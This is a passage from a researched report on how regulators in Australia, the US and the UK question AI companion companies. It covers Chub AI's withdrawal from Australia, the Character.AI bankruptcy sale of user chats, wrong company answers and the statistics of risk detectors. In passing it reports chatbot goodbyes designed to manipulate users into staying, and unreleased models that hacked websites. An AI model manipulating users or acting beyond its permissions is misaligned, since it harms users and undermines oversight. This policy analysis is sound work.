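eSafety may still have played a part. It says that Chub AI decided to withdraw while eSafety was "engaging service providers about specific expectations to protect children". Perhaps this contact was enough to persuade the company that Australia was not worth the trouble. In that case, a regulator with no power to compel answers might have achieved the same result with a polite letter.

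Alternatively, Chub AI may have left because it expected a notice, which would have carried heavy daily penalties for refusing to answer. In that case, the power to demand information would have had an effect before eSafety used it. The approaching codes are another plausible explanation, because a service with no safety staff and no output filters would have struggled to comply with them. eSafety's findings do not include the company's reason for leaving, and the dates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

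The block was probably an improvement for many Australian children, because Chub AI had fewer protections than the other three services. But only about eight of the 1,950 children in eSafety's survey (0.4%) had used it, which would be equivalent to roughly 10,000 children across the country.

A national block also has drawbacks. Chub AI's lawful adult users lost their characters and conversations along with everyone else. As far as eSafety reports, people who had become attached to a companion got no gradual reduction in access like the one at Character.AI. Some users will have moved to other companions, which may be no safer.

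Others will have stayed by using a VPN to hide their country. Chub AI had already told Australians to do this to reach restricted characters.

This makes it very hard for a regulator to detect the remaining users. If 10,000 Australians used a companion before a block and 2,000 continued through VPN servers in Singapore, the company's records would place those 2,000 in Singapore. The company could then truthfully report that its systems had detected no users in Australia. Surveys and hospital records might still reveal harm to them, but the company's answers would not.

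Chub AI answered the notice after leaving Australia, but it still had to report on July to September, when Australians could use the service. eSafety therefore learned about the missing filters and the lack of safety staff. eSafety would have much less reason to send Chub AI another notice, and it could not easily find out whether the service had improved. People in other countries can still use Chub AI, and eSafety lists no improvements that would protect them.

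### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to KQED, its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that the company had high legal costs and had struggled to make a profit, and that potential investors were worried about litigation. Adams put the number of states and territories investigating the company at 46.

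Character.AI's finances were bad enough to explain most of its trouble. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. These figures come from Adams's declaration, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company then cut costs by using cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. It also introduced advertising and in-app purchases, but by August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

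*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. Answering the FTC and eSafety must have cost Character.AI some money in lawyers' fees and staff time. But computing alone cost it an average of $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, so it would very likely have gone bankrupt without the two inquiries. The inquiries were also a small part of its legal troubles, which included wrongful death lawsuits and dozens of state investigations.

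### The fight over the chats

The bankruptcy made users' private conversations an asset that Character.AI could sell to pay its debts. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology, not including the chats. For the app and its users' accounts, Character.AI selected an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier. When the judge insisted on knowing who was behind the bidder, Character.AI named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

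In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms of the sale. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The records included conversations about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, as well as risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

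Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have resold people's data and would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete the data when people asked. The policy had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that states had set out in October for any sale. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called bankruptcy "kind of a 'get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge' situation", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

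The attorneys general also complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks that it had not given to the court, the states or its users. Regulators have spent years trying to get this sort of information from companion companies. The FTC may already have some of it, if Character.AI filed a special report before the bankruptcy.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", and Disney won its licence for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid for the app included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for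 7 and 8 December. The court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data and advise the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that adults' chats would move to the new owner so that adults could keep using their accounts, and that the sale would exclude all under-18s' accounts and their data. This is a large concession to the attorneys general, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If a child had signed up as an adult and the newer age checks did not detect this, that child's conversations would go to Smirks and Pangs too.

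The sale also includes Character.AI's models. Jones points out that a model may retain personal information from the conversations used to train it, even after the company deletes those conversations. The FTC addressed this problem in its 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which required the company to destroy models built with data from children under 13 who had used its Kurbo programme. The attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to exclude from the sale models trained on sensitive data.

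## What can company answers not show?

Regulators have mostly had to trust what companies tell them. The eSafety Commissioner ran no technical tests on the four companion services and expected them to answer truthfully. But companies sometimes get their own facts wrong, and even an honest company cannot report something it never measured.

### Wrong answers

The best-documented mistakes in company answers come from online services other than AI companions. In July 2023 Ofcom ordered TikTok to report how many British parents and teenagers had switched on Family Pairing, its parental control feature. Ofcom planned to publish the figures in a child safety report to help parents judge which platforms to allow. TikTok answered in September. In December, while the two were discussing what Ofcom could publish, TikTok disclosed that a technical issue had made its figures inaccurate, according to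 Stephenson Harwood.

At a late stage, Ofcom had to cut the report's findings on the effectiveness of TikTok's parental controls. Research Live's *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875m over information sharing breach* reports that TikTok eventually supplied accurate but partial data, more than seven months late. The £1.875 million fine was reduced by 25% from £2.5 million because TikTok admitted liability and settled. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023) adds that the fine would have been much higher if TikTok had not reported the mistake itself.

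One wrong answer to a regulator that became public concerned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. OnlyFans used software to estimate a new user's age from a selfie. Anyone who appeared younger than a "challenge age" had to prove they were over 18 in another way. The site's owner, Fenix, told Ofcom that the challenge age was 23, but it was 20. A 17-year-old whom the software estimated to be 21 would therefore have got in without further checks.

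Ofcom published the wrong number in October 2022 and later had to correct it. Fenix took more than 16 months to discover the error, and only did when the software's supplier pointed it out. Ofcom (2025) fined Fenix £1.05 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

Ofcom learned of both errors from the companies, so nobody knows how many other wrong answers it has accepted. Companion companies could easily make the same kind of mistake as Fenix because many of them depend on outside suppliers. Chai, for example, left the hosting and safety checks of one model to a partner. Discounts for companies that report their own errors reduce the penalty for carelessness, but they are probably worth it while regulators have so few other ways to find them.

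### Unanswered questions and unpaid fines

A company can also leave questions blank. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter a transparency notice with 31 questions about child sexual exploitation. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later. In its report, X left five questions or parts of questions unanswered and answered many others incompletely. X filled the gaps in May, after eSafety complained.

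eSafety fined the company A$610,500 that October, according to Cosoleto, in *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses court challenge*. X argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected that argument in October 2024 (eSafety (2024) welcomed the ruling), and X lost again on appeal. In eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*, the regulator stresses that a merger between foreign companies does not end their duties under Australian law. This could matter for companions, since Character.AI's app may soon have a new owner.

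X eventually admitted the breach. On 21 May 2026, more than three years after its incomplete report, the court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, wrote that a penalty near the maximum was right for such a large company, so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business". But both sides accepted that the maximum for the five-week breach was A$687,500. eSafety had warned the companion services of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, so the threat may be much weaker in practice than it sounds.

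Ofcom has recently fined several pornography companies for ignoring its questions. It fined AVS Group £50,000, with daily penalties if the company still did not answer (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom fines AVS Group GBP 1 million over children's access to pornography*). It fined 8579 LLC £50,000 in February 2026 (Ofcom, 2026), Youngtek Solutions £100,000 in May, and another provider £30,000 in September. Each company also received a much larger fine for failing to check users' ages. The fines for not answering were far smaller than those TikTok and Fenix received for wrong answers that they later corrected, though the difference in size between the companies may explain that.

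By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, to 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Only two had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that most of the smaller services Ofcom has pursued are based overseas. Some have deliberately registered in countries that require them to disclose little about themselves.

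Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested letting Ofcom ask a court to cut off a service's UK income, or block the service in the UK, solely because the service had not paid a fine. That would give small foreign companies a reason to answer information orders. But a block would also cut off lawful adult users, as Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia did.

### How to check an answer

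Fines do little to deter false answers if nobody checks the answers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares US food labels to rules that make AI companies describe their training data. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

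A regulator could check companions in a similar way. Suppose a company reports that 0.1% of its chatbot's replies to minors were sexual. An auditor could draw 10,000 replies to minors at random and, if the company's figure was right, would expect about ten to be sexual. If the auditor found 50, the company would need to explain the difference. But someone outside the company would have to read thousands of messages from private conversations with children. An auditor who worked on the company's premises and reported only totals would reduce the intrusion but not remove it.

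Some answers are much easier to check than others. Shen and colleagues advise governments against requiring disclosures that nobody can yet verify, unless they also build a way to verify them. An auditor can check a company's count of sexual replies, but can hardly test its statement that it "takes children's interests into account" when it designs characters. Regulators would do well to ask fewer questions that invite such statements.

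### Data that nobody collected

Australian law requires a company to answer a notice only "to the extent" that it can. Wheelahan noted that the two sides could have argued at length about what X was capable of reporting. A companion company that never recorded how often its filters fail could more simply argue that it has no figure to report.

A regulator must also know what to request. Kwon and Casper make this argument about advanced AI systems that companies use only internally. Users complain about released products, researchers test them and journalists write about them. An internal system produces none of these signals. A bill in the US Congress would let regulators demand code, training data and models, but Kwon and Casper point out that this power is of little use if regulators do not know which companies have something to hand over.

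The argument applies only partly to AI companions, since anyone can open an account and talk to one. But outsiders can't see a company's experiments or the scores it gives its users, just as they can't see its internal systems. Kwon and Casper raise the possibility of a company using a powerful internal AI system to study people's emotional responses and make a product more engaging. A teenager would notice only that the chatbot had become more enjoyable to talk to. Unless a regulator asked about such a system, the company could answer every question truthfully without mentioning it.

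Answers also go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, even if the company considered each adjustment too small to report. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all trained models on users' conversations, so a description of a chatbot written in September may be inaccurate by December.

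Kwon and Casper review several remedies. New York's RAISE Act makes the largest AI developers register with the state, so regulators know whom to question but not what systems the companies run. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. This works only if employees recognise a problem and will risk their careers to report it. Both laws cover developers of the most advanced models, so they don't apply to most companion companies.

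Regulators could also make companies keep a record of every system change and safety test. This seems the most promising remedy for AI companions because the record need not contain any private conversations. A regulator could look up what changed in the week that complaints rose. But small companies would have more paperwork, and the regulator would need staff who can understand the records.

### Do orders discourage research?

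The FTC demanded the chatbot companies' internal research, but a company that had done none would have nothing to hand over. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against studying whether a companion makes teenagers lonelier, since a bad result could go to a regulator and later be used in a lawsuit.

There is little direct evidence that this happens. Shen and colleagues argue that a Californian law on training data gives developers a "powerful disincentive" to disclose everything, because their disclosures could help people sue them over copyright or privacy. But that argument is about disclosing facts a company already knows, not deciding what to study, and Shen and colleagues do not measure how companies responded.

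The nearest example of information orders discouraging companies from collecting data is the social media companies whose age estimates never went below 13. But if they were avoiding finding out about child users, the reason was the children's privacy law, not the FTC's questions. Nomi stopped recording some of its error rates, but it may well have done so before eSafety's notice arrived.

The FTC's order and a lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents did not stop OpenAI from measuring how many ChatGPT users showed signs of planning suicide. The company published an estimate in October 2025, a few weeks after it received the order and while the lawsuit was under way. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and may have kept less flattering research private.

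If orders do discourage research, legislators could require companies to measure certain harms, so that companies would no longer benefit from not studying them. Legislators could instead protect internal research from use in court, much as Congress restricted the FTC's line-of-business data to statistical uses in 1980. The serious drawback of that protection is that a bereaved family could lose its best evidence that a company had known about a danger.

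### Companions that no order reaches

The FTC ordered only seven companies to answer, and eSafety ordered four. Neither regulator questioned Novi, whose service joi.com had about half as many monthly users in late 2025 as Character.AI had a year later.

Foreign services can also leave a country when its regulator takes an interest in them. Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom can begin seeking a court order against a site only while the site is breaking the rules. A site that blocks British users therefore avoids an order, although it could easily return. Griffiths asked for a power to seek orders in advance against such sites. This power would help with a service that withdrew, as Chub AI did in Australia, but it would require a court to restrict a company that was no longer breaking the law.

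Some companions are not run by a company. Someone with a suitable computer can download a community-made model, like those Chub AI used, and run it at home as a companion. No company would have a record of the conversations, so a regulator would have nobody to send an order to. The regulator could ask the websites that host the models how often people download them, but download counts would not show whether or how often people then talk to them.

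Surveys can reach these users, so Ofcom did not need to order any chatbot company to count them. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026) reported that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots, that about two thirds of adults used them, and that people in both groups turned to them for companionship.

Surveys work less well for small services. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children, 0.3%, or about six children, had used Nomi. At that rate, a survey would need more than 30,000 children to include 100 Nomi users.

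### False ages

In the same survey, 2% of Australian children said they had used a companion app meant for adults, which would be about 50,000 children nationwide. A company that relies on self-declared ages would count nearly all of them as adults.

When teenagers claim to be adults, a company's answers can understate both the number of minors on its service and the share of them who receive sexual replies. For example, a service might have 10,000 users who say they are teenagers. It filters their chats, and 1% of them (100 people) receive a sexual reply. Another 5,000 teenagers have claimed to be adults, many of them to reach sexual content, and 40% of them (2,000) receive it. The company would truthfully report that 1% of its known teenage users had received sexual replies, but the real share among all its teenage users would be 14% (2,100 out of 15,000).

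Better age checks would make the figures more accurate but harder to compare over time. If the company found all 5,000 hidden teenagers in June, its count of minors would rise by half that month even if no new children joined. A regulator should therefore ask when a company changed its age checks, and request figures for the period around that date calculated under both the old and new checks. The checks could also reduce adults' privacy, since they may have to submit a selfie or identity document to a company that already holds their private conversations.

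### Counting people at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That was 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure.

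The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning is very hard to measure when it is so small. Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show these signs. Its detector catches 90% of them, or 1,350 people, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 999 people. The company would get about 2,349 alerts, and only 57% of them would be right.

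If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other users instead, there would be 9,985 false alerts, and only 12% of all alerts would be right. That share is low because even 1% of the users who are not at risk far outnumber all the users who are. Most people would probably think a detector with a 1% false alarm rate was good.

The table compares three companies with a million users each. Companies A and B have the two detectors just described. Company C has twice as many users at risk and a detector that misses most of them.

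| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Share of them that the detector catches | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Share of other users wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct alerts | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alerts | 999 | 9,985 | 997 |
| **Total alerts** | **2,349** | **11,335** | **2,347** |

If a regulator published only the totals, Company B would look almost five times as dangerous as Company A, although both have the same number of users at risk. Company C would look as safe as Company A. A regulator therefore cannot compare counts of flagged users between companies unless each company also supplies its detector's error rates. eSafety requested these rates but did not get them in numerical form.

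With those rates, a regulator can correct the totals. If a service has N users, and its detector catches a share c of those at risk and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

users at risk = (alerts − N × f) ÷ (c − f)

For Company B, this gives (11,335 − 10,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 1,500. The correction works only if the error rates are very accurate. If Company B reported a false alarm rate of 1% when it was really 1.1%, the regulator would estimate about 2,600 users at risk, roughly 75% too many.

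Accurate error rates are expensive to obtain. A company can estimate how many of its alerts are false by having trained staff read a sample of flagged conversations. Staff must also read unflagged conversations to estimate how many at-risk people the detector misses. At Company A, only about one in 6,650 unflagged users is at risk, so someone who read the chats of 10,000 of them would expect to find one or two.

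Running the detector on test messages whose correct labels are already known takes less work, and Ofcom could require this of services it regulates. But testers tend to choose difficult messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* says that the company deliberately made its mental health tests challenging and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Test scores can show which of two detectors is better, but a regulator should not use them directly in the formula.

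Companies can also choose what to count. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company that reported the share of messages would look seven times safer than one that reported the share of users, even if their users were equally unwell. OpenAI also cautions that such rare conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

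The suicide estimate is also limited to explicit signs, so it probably misses some of the people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges in *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

Publishing the figures could also change them. According to Shen and colleagues, after the United States required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. If a regulator praised companies for referring many users to crisis lines, a company could lower its detector's threshold and show a crisis line to thousands of people who didn't need one. Regulators could discourage this by also asking what share of alerts were correct.

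### Does heavy use cause harm?

Suppose a regulator solved all these problems and learned exactly who used a companion and how each person felt. It might find that, among 1,000 teenagers, 60 of the 200 heavy users (30%) were depressed, compared with 80 of the other 800 (10%). Depression would be three times as common among heavy users, but these figures would not show that heavy use caused the difference.

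But depressed teenagers may be more likely to turn to a companion. In that case, a time limit would not make them less depressed and might take away something that helps. Bullying at school could also cause both the depression and the heavy use, and the same figures fit all three explanations.

Data from several months would help a little. If teenagers usually became depressed after they started using a companion heavily, the depression could not have caused the early use, but something else, such as bullying, could still have caused both. Companies can also measure how long a 15-year-old spends chatting, but they rarely know how that teenager is doing away from the app, including how well they sleep and whether they still see their friends.

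Asking users directly does not reliably show long-term effects either. In eSafety's survey, 85% of the children who had used a companion or assistant said one had made them feel something positive, and 47% said one had made them feel something negative. A child may accurately remember feeling upset after a chat without knowing whether months of chats have made them lonelier.

Outside studies of loneliness face the same difficulty. The Congressional Research Service reviewed two, one of which found momentary relief and the other growing loneliness. Both findings can be true, because something that comforts people briefly can still harm them over time. The people in the second study may also have been getting lonelier anyway.

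Random assignment can separate these explanations. In an A/B test, a company might give a one-hour daily limit to a random half of its teenage users. The two halves would start out almost identical on average, including in how many were depressed or bullied. If the half with the limit later sent fewer distressed messages, the limit would be the likely cause.

Companies run A/B tests mainly to improve their products, so they tend to measure usage time and revenue. The 2025 experiment on manipulative goodbyes showed that certain replies kept people chatting longer, but not that the extra time harmed them. An A/B test can also mislead if people switch services. A teenager who reaches the limit on one app may carry on with another chatbot, and the first company would record only that the teenager stopped using its app.

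In an outside trial, researchers could assign some volunteers to use a companion and others to do without, then measure loneliness in both groups with the same questionnaire. This would test whether people are better off with a companion than without one, which company tests usually leave out. However, volunteers may not resemble the heaviest users, a trial of a few weeks can miss slow changes, and no responsible researcher would assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that might encourage self-harm.

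Trials are also too small to study the rarest harms. Suppose a safety feature cut the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.10%. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect one or two cases without the feature and one with it, too few to tell whether it worked. A company that tested the feature on a million users, giving it to half of them, would expect 750 cases without it and 500 with it.

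Even an imperfect detector would clearly show that difference. With Company A's detector, the two groups would produce about 1,174 and 950 alerts, so false alarms would make a fall of a third look like a fall of a fifth. This is the best reason for a regulator to demand companies' A/B tests, since only the companies have enough users to run them. A regulator could also ask a company to introduce a new safety feature to randomly chosen users first, but the remaining users would have to wait for a feature that might protect them.

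When Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in late 2025, users aged 17 years and 11 months lost their companions, while those who had just turned 18 kept theirs. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar, so researchers could have compared their wellbeing over the following months, much as in an experiment. They would have needed reliable ages, consent and a way to contact the users. Character.AI now says that minors' accounts and data will not pass to the app's new owner. If nobody preserves those records, the comparison may no longer be possible.

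## How does a study lead to a rule, a law or a lawsuit?

For the FTC's companion study to make any company change its chatbot, the FTC would have to write a rule or sue the company, or a legislature would have to pass a law. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, wants the evidence to come first. But several states have already passed laws, and Australia settled its binding codes before it sent companies its questions.

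### The slow route to a rule

Section 18 of the FTC Act, which covers unfair or deceptive practices, gives the FTC its general power to write consumer protection rules. Both "unfair" and "deceptive" have legal tests, although Chief Justice Roberts called the idea of such practices "startlingly abstract" in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

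Before the FTC proposes a rule, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. It can point to orders it has already issued against companies, or to other information that indicates a widespread pattern. A 6(b) study can supply that information. Suppose the special reports showed that five of the seven companies had chatbots that pleaded with teenagers not to log off. That would probably count as a widespread pattern, even though the FTC hand-picked the companies, because the five could together have tens of millions of users.

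But prevalence only allows the FTC to begin the rulemaking process. It would also have to show that the pleading was deceptive or caused substantial injury, and the companies' answers may contain little evidence of injury. The FTC must then publish an early notice, a full proposal and a final explanation, and take comments during the process. It must offer an informal hearing, at which people may be able to cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. A company could reasonably object to an average drawn from its rivals' confidential answers if it had no way to check them.

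The process can take less than two years if hardly anyone defends the practice. The FTC published its first notice about fake online reviews in October 2022 and adopted a rule in August 2024. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires that analysis when a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and a rule on companions could easily pass that threshold. The companion study would help with the analysis, since the FTC asked how much money each company makes from each age group.

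### Sugary cereal and the "national nanny"

Congress has largely stopped the FTC from making rules against unfair advertising to children. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny" (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026). In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for that rule, or for any rule from a "substantially similar" proceeding. The FTC can still write rules against deceptive advertising to children.

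The ban would not stop a rule about sexual role-play with teenagers, because that is not advertising. It might matter if a chatbot character urged an eight-year-old to buy it a virtual gift. The company could argue that this was children's advertising and that the FTC could act only if the character had misled the child.

The episode also made the FTC cautious about testing the limits of its authority. At a hearing in April 2026, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, brought up the episode and said that Congress had refused to fund the agency until it reformed, according to *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026). Ferguson agreed with Cruz that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator".

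### A faster route for younger children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives the FTC a simpler procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and adopts a rule, without having to show that a practice is prevalent or allow cross-examination. This can still take years. The FTC began reviewing its children's privacy rule in 2019 and did not finalise the changes until January 2025.

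COPPA protects only the personal information of children under 13. The FTC could use it to restrict what a companion company does with what a 10-year-old tells its chatbot, but not to stop the chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old.

| Suspected harm | Could a section 18 rule reach it? | Could a COPPA rule reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual chats with a 15-year-old | Possibly, as an unfair practice | No |
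| Replies that encourage suicide | Possibly, as an unfair practice | No |
| Features that make users dependent | Possibly, but injury would be hard to prove | No, except for how they use young children's data |
| Selling what a 10-year-old confided | Possibly | Yes |
| Selling what a 15-year-old confided | Possibly | No |
| A character urging a child to buy something | Perhaps only if it misleads the child | Only the use of the child's data |

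Companies could also challenge many of these rules under the First Amendment, especially rules on what a chatbot may write. A new law would face the same challenge, but legislators do not have to prove that a practice is prevalent or work within a 1998 privacy act.

### A study that changed the law

The FTC's study of generic drugs is an example of how a 6(b) study can contribute to legislation. Under US law, the maker of a brand-name drug could delay approval of a cheaper copy for 30 months by suing over a patent. Some makers then registered further patents, sued again and delayed approval by another 30 months.

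In 2001, after the White House had cleared its questions, the FTC sent orders to nearly 80 drug companies. It reported in July 2002 that brand-name companies had used later patents to get extra delays of 4 to 40 months for eight drugs. It recommended allowing only one automatic delay for each generic application and requiring brand-name and generic companies to send regulators certain agreements between them. The Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule limiting the delays in June 2003. That December, Congress put versions of both recommendations into a Medicare law.

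Legislators were already working on the problem, so the FTC did not do this alone. But it had counted how often companies used a particular loophole, and it proposed a small change to close it. By contrast, Congress did not pass the broad laws on data brokers that the FTC asked for in 2014.

The companion study could produce both general and specific recommendations. If it recommended only "Make companions safer for teenagers", legislators would still have to decide most of what the law should require. They could write a law much more easily from a finding that four of the seven companies kept a teenager in the adult version after the teenager had mentioned being 14, together with a proposal to forbid this practice.

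### A study followed by a lawsuit

Pharmacy benefit managers run prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers, negotiating prices and deciding which drugs a plan prefers. In June 2022 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to the six largest. In July 2024 its staff said in an interim report that the three largest handled nearly 80% of US prescriptions and that the industry's structure let them raise costs and squeeze independent pharmacies.

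Ten weeks later the FTC brought a case against those three companies, Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx. It accused them of favouring insulin with high list prices because they earned larger rebates on it, while some patients had to pay more. Express Scripts settled in February 2026.

The published evidence doesn't establish that the study led to the case. The interim report dealt largely with pharmacies and cancer drugs, while the case was about insulin. The FTC can also investigate a company separately while studying the whole industry. Even if the study didn't uncover the violation, it probably helped staff understand how rebates work.

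Express Scripts sued the FTC three days before the agency brought its case, demanding that it withdraw the interim report. The FTC kept studying the industry after bringing the case. In a second interim report, published in January 2025, it estimated that pharmacies owned by the three companies had made $7.3 billion over six years by charging more for certain drugs than it cost to acquire them.

### When answers become evidence

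The FTC can run a 6(b) study without a law enforcement purpose, but no general rule stops it from using the answers in a later case. It can cite a special report in court, and a judge can order protection for any trade secrets in it. A company cannot refuse to answer on the ground that it might incriminate itself, because only individuals have that right in the United States.

Ferguson told MLex that the companies' answers would help the FTC understand what consumers expect from chatbots, and so "judge the falsity" of what companies say about them. In the order he described, the FTC learns how chatbots work, then establishes what consumers expect, and only then sues under well-established legal principles.

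Suppose a company told parents that its filters prevented sexual conversations with teenagers, but disclosed in its special report that 2% of its teenage users had such conversations each month. On a service with 500,000 teenage users, that would be 10,000 people. FTC staff would probably then send a civil investigative demand for the emails of whoever approved the promise.

A case like this would suit the current FTC, which has mostly sued AI companies over false claims. For example, it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". A company that advertised its AI companion as a therapist could face a similar order. The FTC has been more reluctant to hold a company responsible for what people do with its product. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews.

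The prospect of a lawsuit is likely to make companies' answers less candid, even though an OpenAI spokesperson promised to engage "constructively" when the study began and Character.AI said it looked forward to collaborating, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Lying in a special report is a crime, but giving a vague answer usually isn't, so a company with something to hide has much more reason to write that it "takes a range of steps" to protect teenagers than to invent a number. The FTC can reduce this problem by asking for figures and original documents, as it did in much of the companion order.

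The FTC could instead promise not to sue over anything a company disclosed. Companies might then answer more frankly, but the worst of them could escape a federal case by disclosing what they had done. The promise also would not bind the states, which could still sue and may be able to obtain the answers.

### A study and an investigation at the same time

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is very different from the companion study. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October 2026 the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI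 giants over recent safety incidents*. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models that had hacked websites.

Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, though the FTC did not name them. Testimony has an advantage over a special report because an investigator who hears a vague answer can immediately ask a follow-up question.

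The investigation has also moved faster than the companion study. The FTC opened it in the summer and was calling witnesses by late October. Nine months into the study, Ferguson could say only that data was arriving. But if the FTC closes the investigation quietly, the public may never learn what the documents contained.

The FTC has asked OpenAI twice about its marketing, safeguards and handling of personal data, once for research and once for a possible lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers will want the two sets of answers to match, and they have probably become more careful about the research answers since the questions for a possible lawsuit arrived.

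Ferguson had told MLex in June, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement". The October demands don't quite reverse that position, because an investigation is not yet a lawsuit. But they show that the FTC can question companies about a suspected harm without finishing a study first. It could do the same with AI companion companies if, for instance, a whistleblower revealed that one had lied to parents.

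### Should legislators wait for the evidence?

Ferguson hopes the companion study will help Congress and the states, whose debates have focused on anecdotes and a few terrible cases. But by the time of his June interview, more than 35 states had already introduced or enacted restrictions on companions. At least seven had enacted specific limits on how chatbots interact with minors, including California, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado. A US Senate committee had unanimously approved a bill to bar minors from using companions. By August, Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety.

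States have also gone to court, and they did not need the FTC's report to do so. In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Ferguson said he respected the lawsuit. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that a group of states was investigating the same month whether OpenAI had harmed its users. On 14 October, several attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading people, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

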